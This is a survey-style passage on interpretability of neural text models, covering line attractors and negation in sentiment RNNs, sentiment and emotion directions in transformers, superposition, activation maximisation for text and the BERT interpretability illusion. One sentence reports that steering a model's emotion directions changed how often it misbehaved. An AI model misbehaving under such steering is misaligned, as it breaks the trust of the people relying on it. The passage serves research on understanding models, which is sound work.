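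To explain this movement, they analysed the update rule, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the input for word t. A *fixed point* is a state h\* that does not change when the input is empty, so h\* = F(h\*, 0). They found these points by adjusting states the network had visited to minimise ‖h − F(h, 0)‖². Each network had about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a nearly straight curve. This curve pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights, so moving along it changes the prediction.

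Near a fixed point, the update rule is roughly linear. If Δh is the state's distance from h\*, then

Δhₜ ≈ JΔhₜ₋₁ + Kxₜ

where J contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and K those with respect to the input. J has certain directions r₁, r₂ and so on, called modes, that it only multiplies by a factor λ. A word x that the network read k steps ago therefore still contributes

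λ₁ᵏ(ℓ₁·Kx)r₁ + λ₂ᵏ(ℓ₂·Kx)r₂ + …

The word adds ℓ₁·Kx to mode 1, and a fraction λ₁ᵏ of that remains after k steps. The time constant τ = 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of words it takes for a contribution to shrink to 37% of its original size.

The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had around 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of the review the slowest mode retains about 84% of what the first word added, compared with 17% for a mode with a time constant of 100. The slowest mode pointed along the line of fixed points. Positive words pushed the state one way along this line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Such a line is called a *line attractor*, because the state returns to it when pushed off but can stay at any point along it.

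Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. The accuracies, in percent, fit this:

| | Yelp | IMDB | Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of one weight per word | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Standard recurrent network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
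| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The top row is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. It beat all four networks on IMDB, and on the treebank the best network was only half a point ahead. So counting words may explain most of the networks' accuracy on these two datasets. The treebank results are well below the 85.4% that the tensor network reached with phrase labels.

The linear description predicts the next state with an error of around 10%, but the errors build up, and a linearised LSTM that reads a whole review is much less accurate than the original. The standard recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation that the other networks lacked.

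*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the line generalizes to more than two classes. N classes give a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. This matches the classifier's arithmetic, since the probabilities depend only on the differences between the N scores.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not study recursive networks, and their method would need some adapting. A recursive network carries no state from word to word, because each merge takes two vectors. A researcher could fix one child as a neutral word and look for values of the other child's vector that the merge leaves unchanged.

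### How "not" changes the words after it

A network that only counts words can't handle "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for what else their best network, a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, was doing. Shuffling the words of each review lowered its accuracy by about four points, to nearly that of a bag-of-words model.

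They began with an invented language in which the right answer was known. Its ordinary words were worth between −2 and 2 points. One modifier doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the signs of the next four. They trained a network to keep a running total. Ordinary words moved the network's state along a line, while modifiers pushed it off the line, where words had a different effect. The state stayed off the line for one word after the doubling modifier and for four after the reversing one.

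In the Yelp network, the researchers didn't know in advance which words were modifiers, so for each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much reading it changed K, the table that determines the effect of the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot, as expected. So did "zero" and "two", which presumably matter before "stars". "Poisoning" and "worst" also changed it a lot, for less obvious reasons.

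The researchers calculated how a modifier changes the effect of the words after it, using 100 positive and 100 negative words. "The" made almost no difference. "Extremely" strengthened both kinds of word, while "not" made positive words more negative and negative words more positive. After "not" or "extremely", the state returned to the line within five to ten words.

Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where the modifiers pushed the state. In the plane defined by these directions, negators were on one side and intensifiers on the other. This resembles unit 2 of the invented recursive network, except that here the scale runs through a mixture of units. The two directions had similar effects on later words but faded at different rates, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words.

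These pushes did not show up in the two directions in which the state varied most, so a researcher who examined only those directions would have found the word counting but missed the negation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the pushes only because they looked for changes in K.

They also removed the mechanism by setting the state's position in the modifier plane to zero after every word, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The network then stopped responding properly to modifiers, and its accuracy on the test reviews fell significantly. Removing a random plane had a negligible effect. This is better evidence than the plots of treebank networks because it shows that the network needs these directions to handle context.

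The same plane gives extra weight to the first words of a review, because the network's initial state lies off the line, on the intensifying side. Moving the initial state out of the plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 points, or 68 reviews. Words near the end also get extra weight, but through a separate effect that takes about 50 words to fade. This effect could partly explain why adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of a text disrupted the classifiers that Donnelly and Roegiest trained on the sentiment neuron's network.

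A short formula describes how K depends on the state:

K(h) ≈ K(h\*) + Σₚ (mₚ·(h − h\*))Aₚ

Here each mₚ is a direction in the hidden state and each Aₚ is a fixed table. Three terms capture 98% of the variation in K across modifiers. Since the network multiplies K by the next word's input, the formula contains products of the state and the word. These products come from the GRU's gates, whereas Socher and colleagues deliberately built the same kind of product into the slices of the tensor network.

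Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then built a classifier on the same principle. It adds up one weight per word, plus extra weights that switch on after a modifier and then fade. Its accuracy on Yelp was 95.63%, compared with 93.57% for the bag of words and 95.84% for the GRU, so it closed about 90% of the gap between them. Because they trained the classifier on the reviews instead of copying its weights from the GRU, its accuracy shows only that the mechanism would be enough to do the job. The evidence that the GRU uses this mechanism comes from the removal experiment.

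Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, describe negation in recurrent networks differently. They approximate the update as hₜ ≈ g(xₜ) + A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, where g gives each word a vector and A gives it a matrix. After "not good", the state is then

g(good) + A(good)·g(not)

so it contains one term for "good" and another for the pair. Longer phrases add further terms in the same way. In trained networks, these terms reflected negation and intensification, more clearly in GRUs and LSTMs than in the standard recurrent network. The approximation requires the state to be small. Still, the two accounts are probably compatible, because both rely on an interaction between the state that "not" leaves behind and the word that follows.

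### Sentiment directions in transformers

The case for directions over single units is stronger for a transformer than for a recurrent network. Each word position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. No nonlinear function acts on the numbers in this vector one by one, so the argument that favoured single tanh units doesn't apply.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers. They varied the adjectives and verbs in sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones. In GPT-2's first layer, the directions from the five methods had cosine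 similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and a random direction scores close to 0.

To check the whole range of values, not only the top, they divided the values for words in ordinary web text into 20 bands and had GPT-4 label samples from each. The bands at the two ends contained mainly positive or negative words, and the middle bands contained mainly neutral ones. They also examined 27 negated words, such as "fail" in "You never fail". Between the first and tenth layers, the value at the negated word switched between the positive and negative sides in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. The direction therefore seems to track the sentiment of a word in context, at least in later layers.

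Two experiments tested whether the models use the direction. In one, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of treebank phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped only their values along the direction, in a single layer of Pythia. With a direction trained specifically to change answers when swapped, the model's answer changed in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for random directions. Directions found by other methods changed it in at most 17.4%, so a direction that separates positive from negative words isn't necessarily the one that influences the output most.

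In the other experiment, they removed the direction at every word and every layer of a larger Pythia model. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, which is 76% of the way to chance. Removing the direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points. The model evidently gathers the sentiment of a clause at the comma, so a comma can have a strongly positive or negative value along the direction. A list of top activators would therefore make little sense without the sentences they came from.

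More recently, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the main axes of these representations as roughly corresponding to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. Steering the model, by adding a multiple of an emotion direction to its hidden vectors, changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved.

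Steering can influence a model in ways that don't occur in normal use. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know the condition agreed that steering between joy and anger had changed the tone as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. The sizes of such effects are also hard to compare across models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports shifts in the expected direction in all nine models tested, but their sizes ranged from about 17 to about 7,600. Much of this variation came from how the models' hidden vectors are spread out, not from how strongly the models represent emotion.

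Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used a more careful control for removal in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models and used them to predict whether tweets were positive or negative. The predictions were 88.7% and 90.7% correct, only about three points below those of a classifier that used the whole hidden vector.

Removing the space that these directions span lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 points, while removing a random space with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than one point. However, the emotion space held far more of the hidden vector's energy (its squared length). In the smaller model, it held 4.7%, compared with 0.8% for the random space. When Khan and colleagues scaled down the emotion removal so that both removals changed the vector by the same amount, removing emotion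 lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than the random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

This weakens the comparisons with random directions in other studies, including those by Tigges and colleagues and by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo. A random direction usually contains little of the hidden vector, so removing it should have little effect whatever the network does. The size of the removed part probably isn't the only cause of the large effects in these studies, but a fairer control would remove equally large parts of the vector that are unrelated to sentiment.

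### More features than units

Superposition, which Olah and colleagues suggested as the reason for the unit that responds to cats and cars, depends on giving each feature its own direction. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length 1, the hidden vector is h = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ. Reading feature j from it gives

wⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but n units allow at most n such directions.

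For example, three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that wᵢ·wⱼ = −0.5 for each pair. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two are present, each with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

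Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network with five features to store and only two dimensions kept the two most important features if all five were usually present. If each feature was usually absent, the network stored more of them, with some interference between them. Words would suit this arrangement, since a typical word is absent from most sentences.

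But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a unit responding to unrelated things doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. The two units that mix sentiment with food and service store only two features, so each feature could have had its own unit. Tigges and colleagues found neutral words spread widely across the middle of their sentiment direction and took this as a sign of superposition, since unrelated features could be affecting the reading. A feature that correlates with sentiment could produce the same spread even in a network with enough units to give every feature its own.

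### A direction still needs a name

Directions remove the need for each feature to have its own unit, and they can reveal a quantity that no single unit tracks. They don't remove the problem of naming. Researchers usually begin with a name, such as "sentiment", and search for a direction that fits labelled examples. With a few dozen adjectives and 768 numbers in each vector, a classifier will almost always find a direction that separates two groups, however one divides the words. The fit to the training words is therefore no evidence for the name, and everything depends on new examples and interventions. (One of the methods used by Tigges and colleagues found the split without labels, although they had chosen the words to be clearly positive or negative.)

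Even a well-tested direction may have several reasonable descriptions. Besides the sentiment direction, y, Tigges and colleagues found a second direction, x, for words with strong sentiment, whether positive or negative. The sum x + y represents positive sentiment, and the difference x − y represents negative sentiment. One researcher could correctly describe the plane containing x and y in terms of "strength" and "sentiment", and another in terms of "positive" and "negative". Tigges and colleagues also suspect that the sentiment direction would split into more specific kinds of sentiment on closer inspection.

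A direction's label may also be accurate for only part of its range of values. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that scaling up the activations in one layer can switch units in later layers on or off. Doubling a hidden vector's value along a "sentiment" direction may therefore not double the sentiment, and a result found at one strength may not hold at another.

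A direction for an emotion is also hard to distinguish from one for the words that usually accompany it. To rule out word matching, Sofroniew and colleagues used stories that didn't name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated this procedure with averaged static word vectors, which ignore context. These vectors also identified the emotions, including in stories about new topics. In one story meant to convey desperation, a man faces arrest after losing his job and his wife, and many of its words often occur near "desperate" in other texts. The directions from stories did better than those from the emotion words alone, but only by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUC. Static word vectors can't show whether a direction influences what the model does. Steering shows that the emotion directions do, but a direction for the vocabulary of desperate situations might have a similar influence.

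## Building the text to which a unit responds most

In existing text, ideas rarely appear apart from the words that usually accompany them. Researchers who study image networks can avoid this kind of problem with feature visualisation, which builds an input from scratch. Since 2018 several groups have tried to do the same with text. Their main obstacle is that words can't be changed by small amounts.

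### The best vector may not be a word

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that gradient ascent works for any network whose derivatives can be computed. That includes language networks, if the search adjusts word vectors instead of pixels. But the vocabulary has only tens of thousands of word vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and nothing in the procedure makes the search stop at one of them.

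Suppose a unit reads a word vector with two numbers and computes max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 1.2). The vocabulary has two words, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Among all vectors of length 1, (0.71, 0.71) activates the unit most, at about 0.21. But that vector isn't a word, and the unit outputs 0 for both real words, since 1 − 1.2 is negative. Taking the nearest word doesn't help, because the two are equally near and neither activates the unit. Starting a gradient search from a real word doesn't help either, because the derivative there is zero.

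Text also cannot be changed imperceptibly, as a photograph can. Even the smallest edit to a sentence, which replaces, adds or deletes one character, is visible to a reader and may reverse the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". For much the same reason, İrsoy and Cardie swapped whole words instead of adding noise.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, applied gradient ascent directly to word vectors, but the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, tried to make such vectors easier to read. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along a text, on the Rotten Tomatoes snippets that the Stanford treebank is based on. They optimised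 the input for all the units at one position of a review together. One penalty kept the vectors short and another pushed them to resemble each other, so that it made sense to average them and list the nearest words.

For one negative review, the lists included "unwatchable" and "brainless", but also "ship", "voices" and "painted". Yuan and colleagues then fed 15 of the listed words per review back to the network, and its classification matched the original one for 93.4% of the reviews. This test is lenient because there are only two possible classifications and the researchers had chosen the positions that contributed most to the original one. Almost any list with the right overall tone would pass. The test also doesn't distinguish between units at the same position.

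### A choice among words that gradually hardens

Poerner and colleagues wanted to use derivatives and still end up with real words. They give every word in the vocabulary a weight at each position of the text, and the input at that position is the weighted sum of all the word vectors. The input is a real word's vector when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

If the weights can take any value, the search may settle on something like five times "dog" minus three times "cat". Softmax prevents this by making the weights positive and making them add up to 1. This is enough in the two-word example, where e₁ + e₂ is 1 for every blend, so the unit stays at 0, as it does for either word. But a unit that computes 4·e₁·e₂ is 1 for an equal blend and 0 for either word, so the search can still end at a blend that no text contains.

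The *Gumbel softmax* adds random noise and a temperature τ:

p = softmax((log q + g)/τ)

Here q is the list of softmax weights and g is a list of random numbers, each equal to −log(−log u) for a u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This noise makes each word's probability of getting the largest value in p equal to its weight in q. The temperature τ controls how much of the total the largest value takes. Suppose two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their noise values are 0.1 and 0.9. The second word then gets 60% of the total at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 0.1. The search lowers τ slowly, so it can use blends of words at the start, but nearly pure words have to produce a strong response by the end.

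Poerner and colleagues tested this on Imaginet, which reads image captions with two GRUs. One GRU predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the picture. They compared the best five-word sequence from each method for 160 randomly chosen units in the layer that makes the predictions. Optimising free vectors, free weights or plain softmax weights could not compete with simply searching the captions. The Gumbel softmax beat the search, by a margin that was highly significant for both GRUs. These are some of the published examples, with the network's own spelling mistakes:

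| Unit | Best sequence in the captions | Activation | Best built sequence | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unit 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
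| "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |

The "race" unit is their example of a meaning that a corpus search misses. The best caption mentions only horses, but the built sequence also contains motorcycles. They conclude that the unit responds to both kinds of racing. That is plausible, but because the sequence mixes the two, it doesn't show that motorcycles alone would activate the unit. Testing a horse-only sequence and a motorcycle-only sequence would have settled this.

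More importantly, the meaning of the "race" unit was fixed before training, like the classes of the 2013 sentiment network, because the unit is the network's score for "race" as the next word. The built text shows which contexts lead the network to predict the word. For the GRUs' hidden units, Poerner and colleagues optimised only groups, because a single unit reaches its limit too easily for the methods to differ much. The Gumbel softmax again beat the corpus search on these groups, but their published examples are all for output units.

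The method revealed a difference between the two GRUs that captions could not. Captions are grammatical, so nearly every sequence taken from them contains words such as "a" and "in", whether or not those words affect the unit's activation. The sequences built for the visual units rarely contained such words, which suggests that these units do not respond to them. The sequences built for the next-word units sometimes included a function word exactly where grammar requires one, as in "under an" before "umbrella".

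### Are BERT's units words?

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), by contrast, argue in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* that forcing the search to end at a word hides what a unit encodes if the unit's best input lies between words. They therefore let the weights on BERT's 30,522 vocabulary entries take any value, and compared the resulting vector with real words only afterwards. The input had a single word position between the markers that open and close every BERT input.

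For a sample of 924 units, the optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each unit, found by trying the whole vocabulary, produced an average of 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest word, which is lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and far lower than that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67). For 99.7% of the units, the word nearest to the optimised vector wasn't the word that activated the unit most. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single units do not encode words.

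The conclusion may be true, but these numbers don't establish it. Suppose word vectors have three numbers, and the third is zero for every word. A unit that computes max(0, e₁ + 10·e₃ − 0.5) gives 0.5 for the word (1, 0, 0) and nothing for the word (0, 1, 0). On real input, it detects the first word perfectly. But the vector of length 1 that activates it most is about (0.10, 0, 0.99). That vector's activation is 9.55, 19 times the word's, and its similarity to the word is only 0.10. The unit would fail both of Baeumel and colleagues' comparisons because e₃ was always zero in training, so training never constrained how the unit responds to it. In BERT, too, the optimised vectors occupied a different part of the space from the words. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors may be adversarial inputs, the equivalent of the high-frequency noise that excites image units.

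A better argument for their conclusion would be based on how each unit responds across the vocabulary, and whether one word or a family of similar words stands out. We also have less reason to expect nameable meanings from the numbers they tested than from most hidden units, because BERT's layers add these numbers directly to the residual stream, where the argument that favoured single tanh units doesn't apply.

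They then repeated the search for groups of units. For each of 100 target words, they selected the units that the word activated most and searched for the vector that maximised the group's average activation. With 10 units per group, the target was the word nearest to this vector in at most 1% of cases. With 250 units, ranked by how close the target brought each unit to its highest activation on any word, the target was nearest in 67% of cases. For example, the vector for the "crowd" group was closest to "crowd", "crowds" and "audience".

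Baeumel and colleagues admit that this may seem circular. They chose the group because "crowd" activates it, then asked what activates it. But a random guess among 30,522 entries would almost never be right, so the result shows that gradient ascent can lead back to a word when enough units constrain it. It doesn't show that a word has 250 units of its own. If the groups are spread evenly over the 9,216 units in BERT's 12 layers, each unit belongs to the groups of about 800 vocabulary entries. The word then corresponds to a pattern across units, and it would be misleading to label any one of them "crowd".

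### Convolutional networks, where the best phrase is easy to find

One kind of text network doesn't need gradient ascent at all. In a simple convolutional network, each unit (called a filter) has a separate list of weights for each of, say, three neighbouring words. Its score for a phrase is

score = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + w₃·f₃

where wᵢ is the vector of word i and fᵢ the weights for that slot. The network computes the score for every three-word window in the text and keeps the highest. Since each word adds its own term, a computer can find the best possible phrase exactly by picking the best word for each slot.

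Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, compared these phrases with the highest-scoring phrases in real text. In a network for electronics reviews, the real phrases scored 30% lower on average.

| Best real phrase | Score | Best possible phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| still working perfect | 6.42 | saves delight invaluable | 9.00 |
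| poorly designed junk | 7.31 | poorly displaying landfill | 10.28 |
| a minor drawback | 6.11 | workstation high-quality drawback | 9.27 |

Most people would find the real phrases easier to name. "High-quality" is a poor guide to a filter whose best real phrase is about drawbacks. Jacovi and colleagues explain such words by how the network learned. In the filter from the first row, "crt" (an old type of screen) has the second-highest score for the first slot, but it rarely or never occurs there next to other high-scoring words. A phrase with "crt" therefore almost never gets the filter's highest score, so training doesn't correct the word's score, which is essentially random. A search for the best possible phrase picks out such words when their scores happen to be high.

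Building a text this way can also merge unrelated patterns. One filter in a network for Yelp reviews responds to phrases such as "was super intriguing" and to phrases beginning with "go wrong", because reviewers mostly write that you can't go wrong with something. Its response to the praise comes mainly from the third slot, and its response to "go wrong" from the first two. The published scores add up to 10.01 for "was super intriguing", 9.74 for "go wrong pairing" and 13.93 for "go wrong intriguing". The combined phrase scores highest but belongs to neither pattern. Jacovi and colleagues separated the two patterns by grouping real phrases according to which slots contribute most.

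Finding the phrase that maximizes a filter's score also doesn't show which words lower it. Another filter scores "is extremely useful" at 9.50 but "is not useful" at only 2.86, because "not" contributes −3.40 in the second slot. Part of this filter's function is apparently to exclude negated praise, which a list of its highest-scoring phrases, real or constructed, would not show. Jacovi and colleagues found these cases by changing one word of a high-scoring phrase and looking for a sharp drop in the score.

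They do provide some support for concentrating on high values. In a network for film reviews, they set a threshold for each filter and replaced every value below it with zero. This discarded about 44% of the values that reached the classifier, and accuracy rose slightly. But they found the separate patterns among all the phrases above a filter's threshold, which are far more numerous than a top ten.

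In a recursive network, the best word for one position depends on the words in the other positions, so this shortcut isn't available. In the invented two-unit network, the word that raises unit 1 most is "good" after "very" but "bad" after "not". A search would also have to keep the parse tree fixed or recompute it after every change.

### Testing a name by repeating it

Researchers can also build text to test a name they already have for a unit. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, did this for convolutional networks that read text character by character, some trained to classify it and others to translate it. For each unit, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation and split them into all their phrases, words and meaningful parts of words. They repeated each piece to the length of an average sentence ("the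 ball the ball the ball") and measured the unit's activation. The three pieces that produced the highest activations became the unit's names.

The method matched one unit with "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another with "sure", "know" and "aware". Testing each word by repeating it alone improves on only reading the ten sentences that activate a unit most, because a word that appears in all ten by coincidence should barely activate the unit by itself.

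To check the names, Na and colleagues defined a unit's selectivity as

(μ₊ − μ₋) / (highest activation − lowest activation)

where μ₊ is the average activation on the test texts and μ₋ the average on sentences that contain none of the three names. Selectivity was highest when the test texts were the repeated names and lowest when they were random sentences. The high value for repeated names is partly built in, since they chose the names for their high activations when repeated. Ordinary sentences that contain a name are a fairer test, and these also gave higher selectivity than random sentences in every dataset.

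Baeumel and colleagues relay an objection from Sajjad and colleagues that the unit may respond to the repetition itself. Repetition can't explain why the unit responds more to "law" than to other candidates, because all of them were repeated. It could explain part of the gap between the unit's responses to repeated names and to ordinary sentences, and repeating randomly chosen phrases would show how much.

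The method is also weak on negation, because repeating "not good" produces "not good not good", in which "good" also comes before "not". A unit that depends on how a word affects its neighbours may respond quite differently to this than to "not good" in a review. Some units also respond to something broader than a phrase. For one unit in a classifier, the top sentences shared a sentiment but few words, and the method returned separate phrases such as "very disappointing". A researcher would still have to work out what the phrases have in common.

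### Asking for fluent text as well

Later methods look for text that excites a unit and also reads reasonably well. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, give each text t the score

f(t) − λ·H(t)

where f(t) is the unit's activation and H(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log P over the tokens (words or pieces of words), with P the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy, and λ sets how much fluency counts. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, works as follows:

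1. It starts with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. For every position in each text, it uses derivatives to shortlist the 512 most promising replacements.
3. It makes 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced from the shortlist, and runs them all through the model.
4. It keeps the best variant for each of eight values of λ, and repeats the process 300 times.

The algorithm uses the derivatives only to choose candidate replacements. It then measures the unit's response to each variant, so it never has to convert a vector into a word.

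Thompson and colleagues ran the algorithm 60 times on one unit in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights. Passages of 12 tokens from the model's training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| End of the built text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
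| example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| %). example, | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The unit also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues infer from the odd combinations of "ie" and "example" that the unit detects several such phrases and adds up the evidence. Writers seldom use both together, so a corpus would probably not reveal this. Even at an ordinary cross-entropy of 4, the unit's response to the built texts exceeded its response to the best passages from 500 million tokens of training text by 1 to 1.5.

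But "example" describes the unit only when its activation is above 5. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that at lower activations it responds to many other things. The search was also unreliable. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start, so a single run might not have reached the range in which the name fits. Thompson and colleagues could not name a second unit, which responded to numbered lists, to words such as "modules" and "subsystem", and to "depending".

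The built texts' advantage over a corpus also shrank when Thompson and colleagues required more fluency. For random directions in the model's hidden vectors, built texts that could be gibberish produced much stronger activations than the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text. When they accepted only built texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the real passages produced slightly stronger activations.

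In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) improved the algorithm and tested it on 205 features that sparse autoencoders had found in two language models. In their best version, a second model rewrites the text every 15 rounds but keeps the tokens that activate the feature most. The rewrite can change several words at once, which helps when no single replacement is an improvement. The resulting texts activated 96.9% of the features more strongly than the strongest known corpus examples did. Texts that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the corpus examples and a description of the feature did so for only 17.3%.

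Part of that 96.9% may come from a generous definition of fluency. Graham and colleagues accepted any text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which they consider the range of human writing, and people's fluency ratings agreed closely with this measure. But by Thompson and colleagues' figures, 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average for real text. The two studies used different models and text lengths, so their scales may not match exactly, but some of the winning texts are probably quite strange.

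The individual findings are more useful than the percentage for naming features. For one feature, the strongest corpus examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but the built texts activated it more strongly by mentioning famous people from the past, so "recent celebrities" would have been too narrow a name. Another feature's published description was misleading, since the feature mostly responds to the number "1".

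*ADAPT* (2026) proposes another way to search for such texts, and claims as an advantage that constructed inputs avoid the accidental associations of any fixed corpus. This is only partly true once the search rewards fluency, because the language model that judges fluency can reintroduce such associations. If a unit responds to "San", for example, the model will favour "Francisco" as the next word, whether or not it increases the unit's response.

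*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) replaces the search with a model trained to write text for any direction it is given. The paper tests the model on 512 features from a sparse autoencoder that was not used to train it. In one hand-picked example, the starting sentence is about letters that stopped coming after a telegram and does not mention war, but all eight texts the model wrote for it mentioned war. Such a model probably favours fluent text even more than a search does, so it may be less likely to find something like "example f.ie.".

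### Strange text and ordinary text

How much the strange inputs matter depends on what the name is for. If the name should predict a unit's activation on film reviews, "saves delight invaluable" is irrelevant, because no reviewer writes that. If it should describe the rule the unit computes, ordinary text can be too uniform to reveal that rule. For example, every caption has function words, so captions can't show that a unit ignores them. A name may also have to hold for text unlike the corpus, such as misspellings or attempts to manipulate a model.

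In either case, a built text is more useful when each word is treated as a separate guess about the filter and checked against real phrases. For "saves delight invaluable", the third word has the most support. "Invaluable" occurs in the filter's third-best real phrase, "isolation proves invaluable", which scores 5.61, and "perfect" and "great" fill the same slot in others. Neither "saves" nor "delight" appears in any of the top seven. This supports naming the filter for praise in the third slot, and "saves" may be no more meaningful than "crt".

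## The BERT study in which a unit's meaning changed with the corpus

A name that fits all of a unit's top activators can still be wrong, because those activators come only from the text the researcher happened to collect. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by comparing the same units' top activators across several corpora. The obvious name for a unit often changed with the corpus.

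### The same units on four corpora

BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and researchers often treat the hidden vector at this marker as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded that vector in the last layer of BERT base for sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, questions paired with passages that may answer them, Wikipedia, and a large collection of novels. None of the four consists of film reviews.

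The researchers found the sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 units, separately in each corpus, and did the same for 33 random directions. As a control, they added 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators read the sets and noted any pattern the sentences shared.

| What the annotators read | Number | Share with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top activators of single units | 25 | 80% |
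| Top activators of random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Most units looked meaningful, but the units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four corpora, whereas a unit with one stable meaning would have had one. In the paper's example, unit 221, the top sentences suggest different meanings in different corpora.

Random directions scored as well as single units, as Szegedy and colleagues also found in image networks. The samples were small, so a real difference of up to about 20 points in either direction could have gone undetected. Still, one would expect equal scores in the residual stream, where single units have no special status.

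### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result by the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents each sentence as a point in space. The Quora questions form one cloud of points and the sentences from novels form another, with little overlap. A unit's value is a position along one axis, so the sentences that activate it most in a corpus are the points at one edge of that corpus's cloud. These points often lie near one another, and BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences will probably have something in common. The same is true of a random direction, because every cloud has an edge in every direction. But the edges of different clouds are unrelated, so the sentences from novels that activate a unit most needn't resemble the questions that activate it most.

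Collecting more novels wouldn't help much, since their sentences would mostly fall in the same cluster as those already collected. Even together, the four corpora cover only a small part of all possible English sentences, so a pattern that holds in all four may still fail in a fifth.

Some of the patterns were probably mistakes by the annotators, who also found a pattern in 14% of the random sets. That rate is far too low to explain the 80%.

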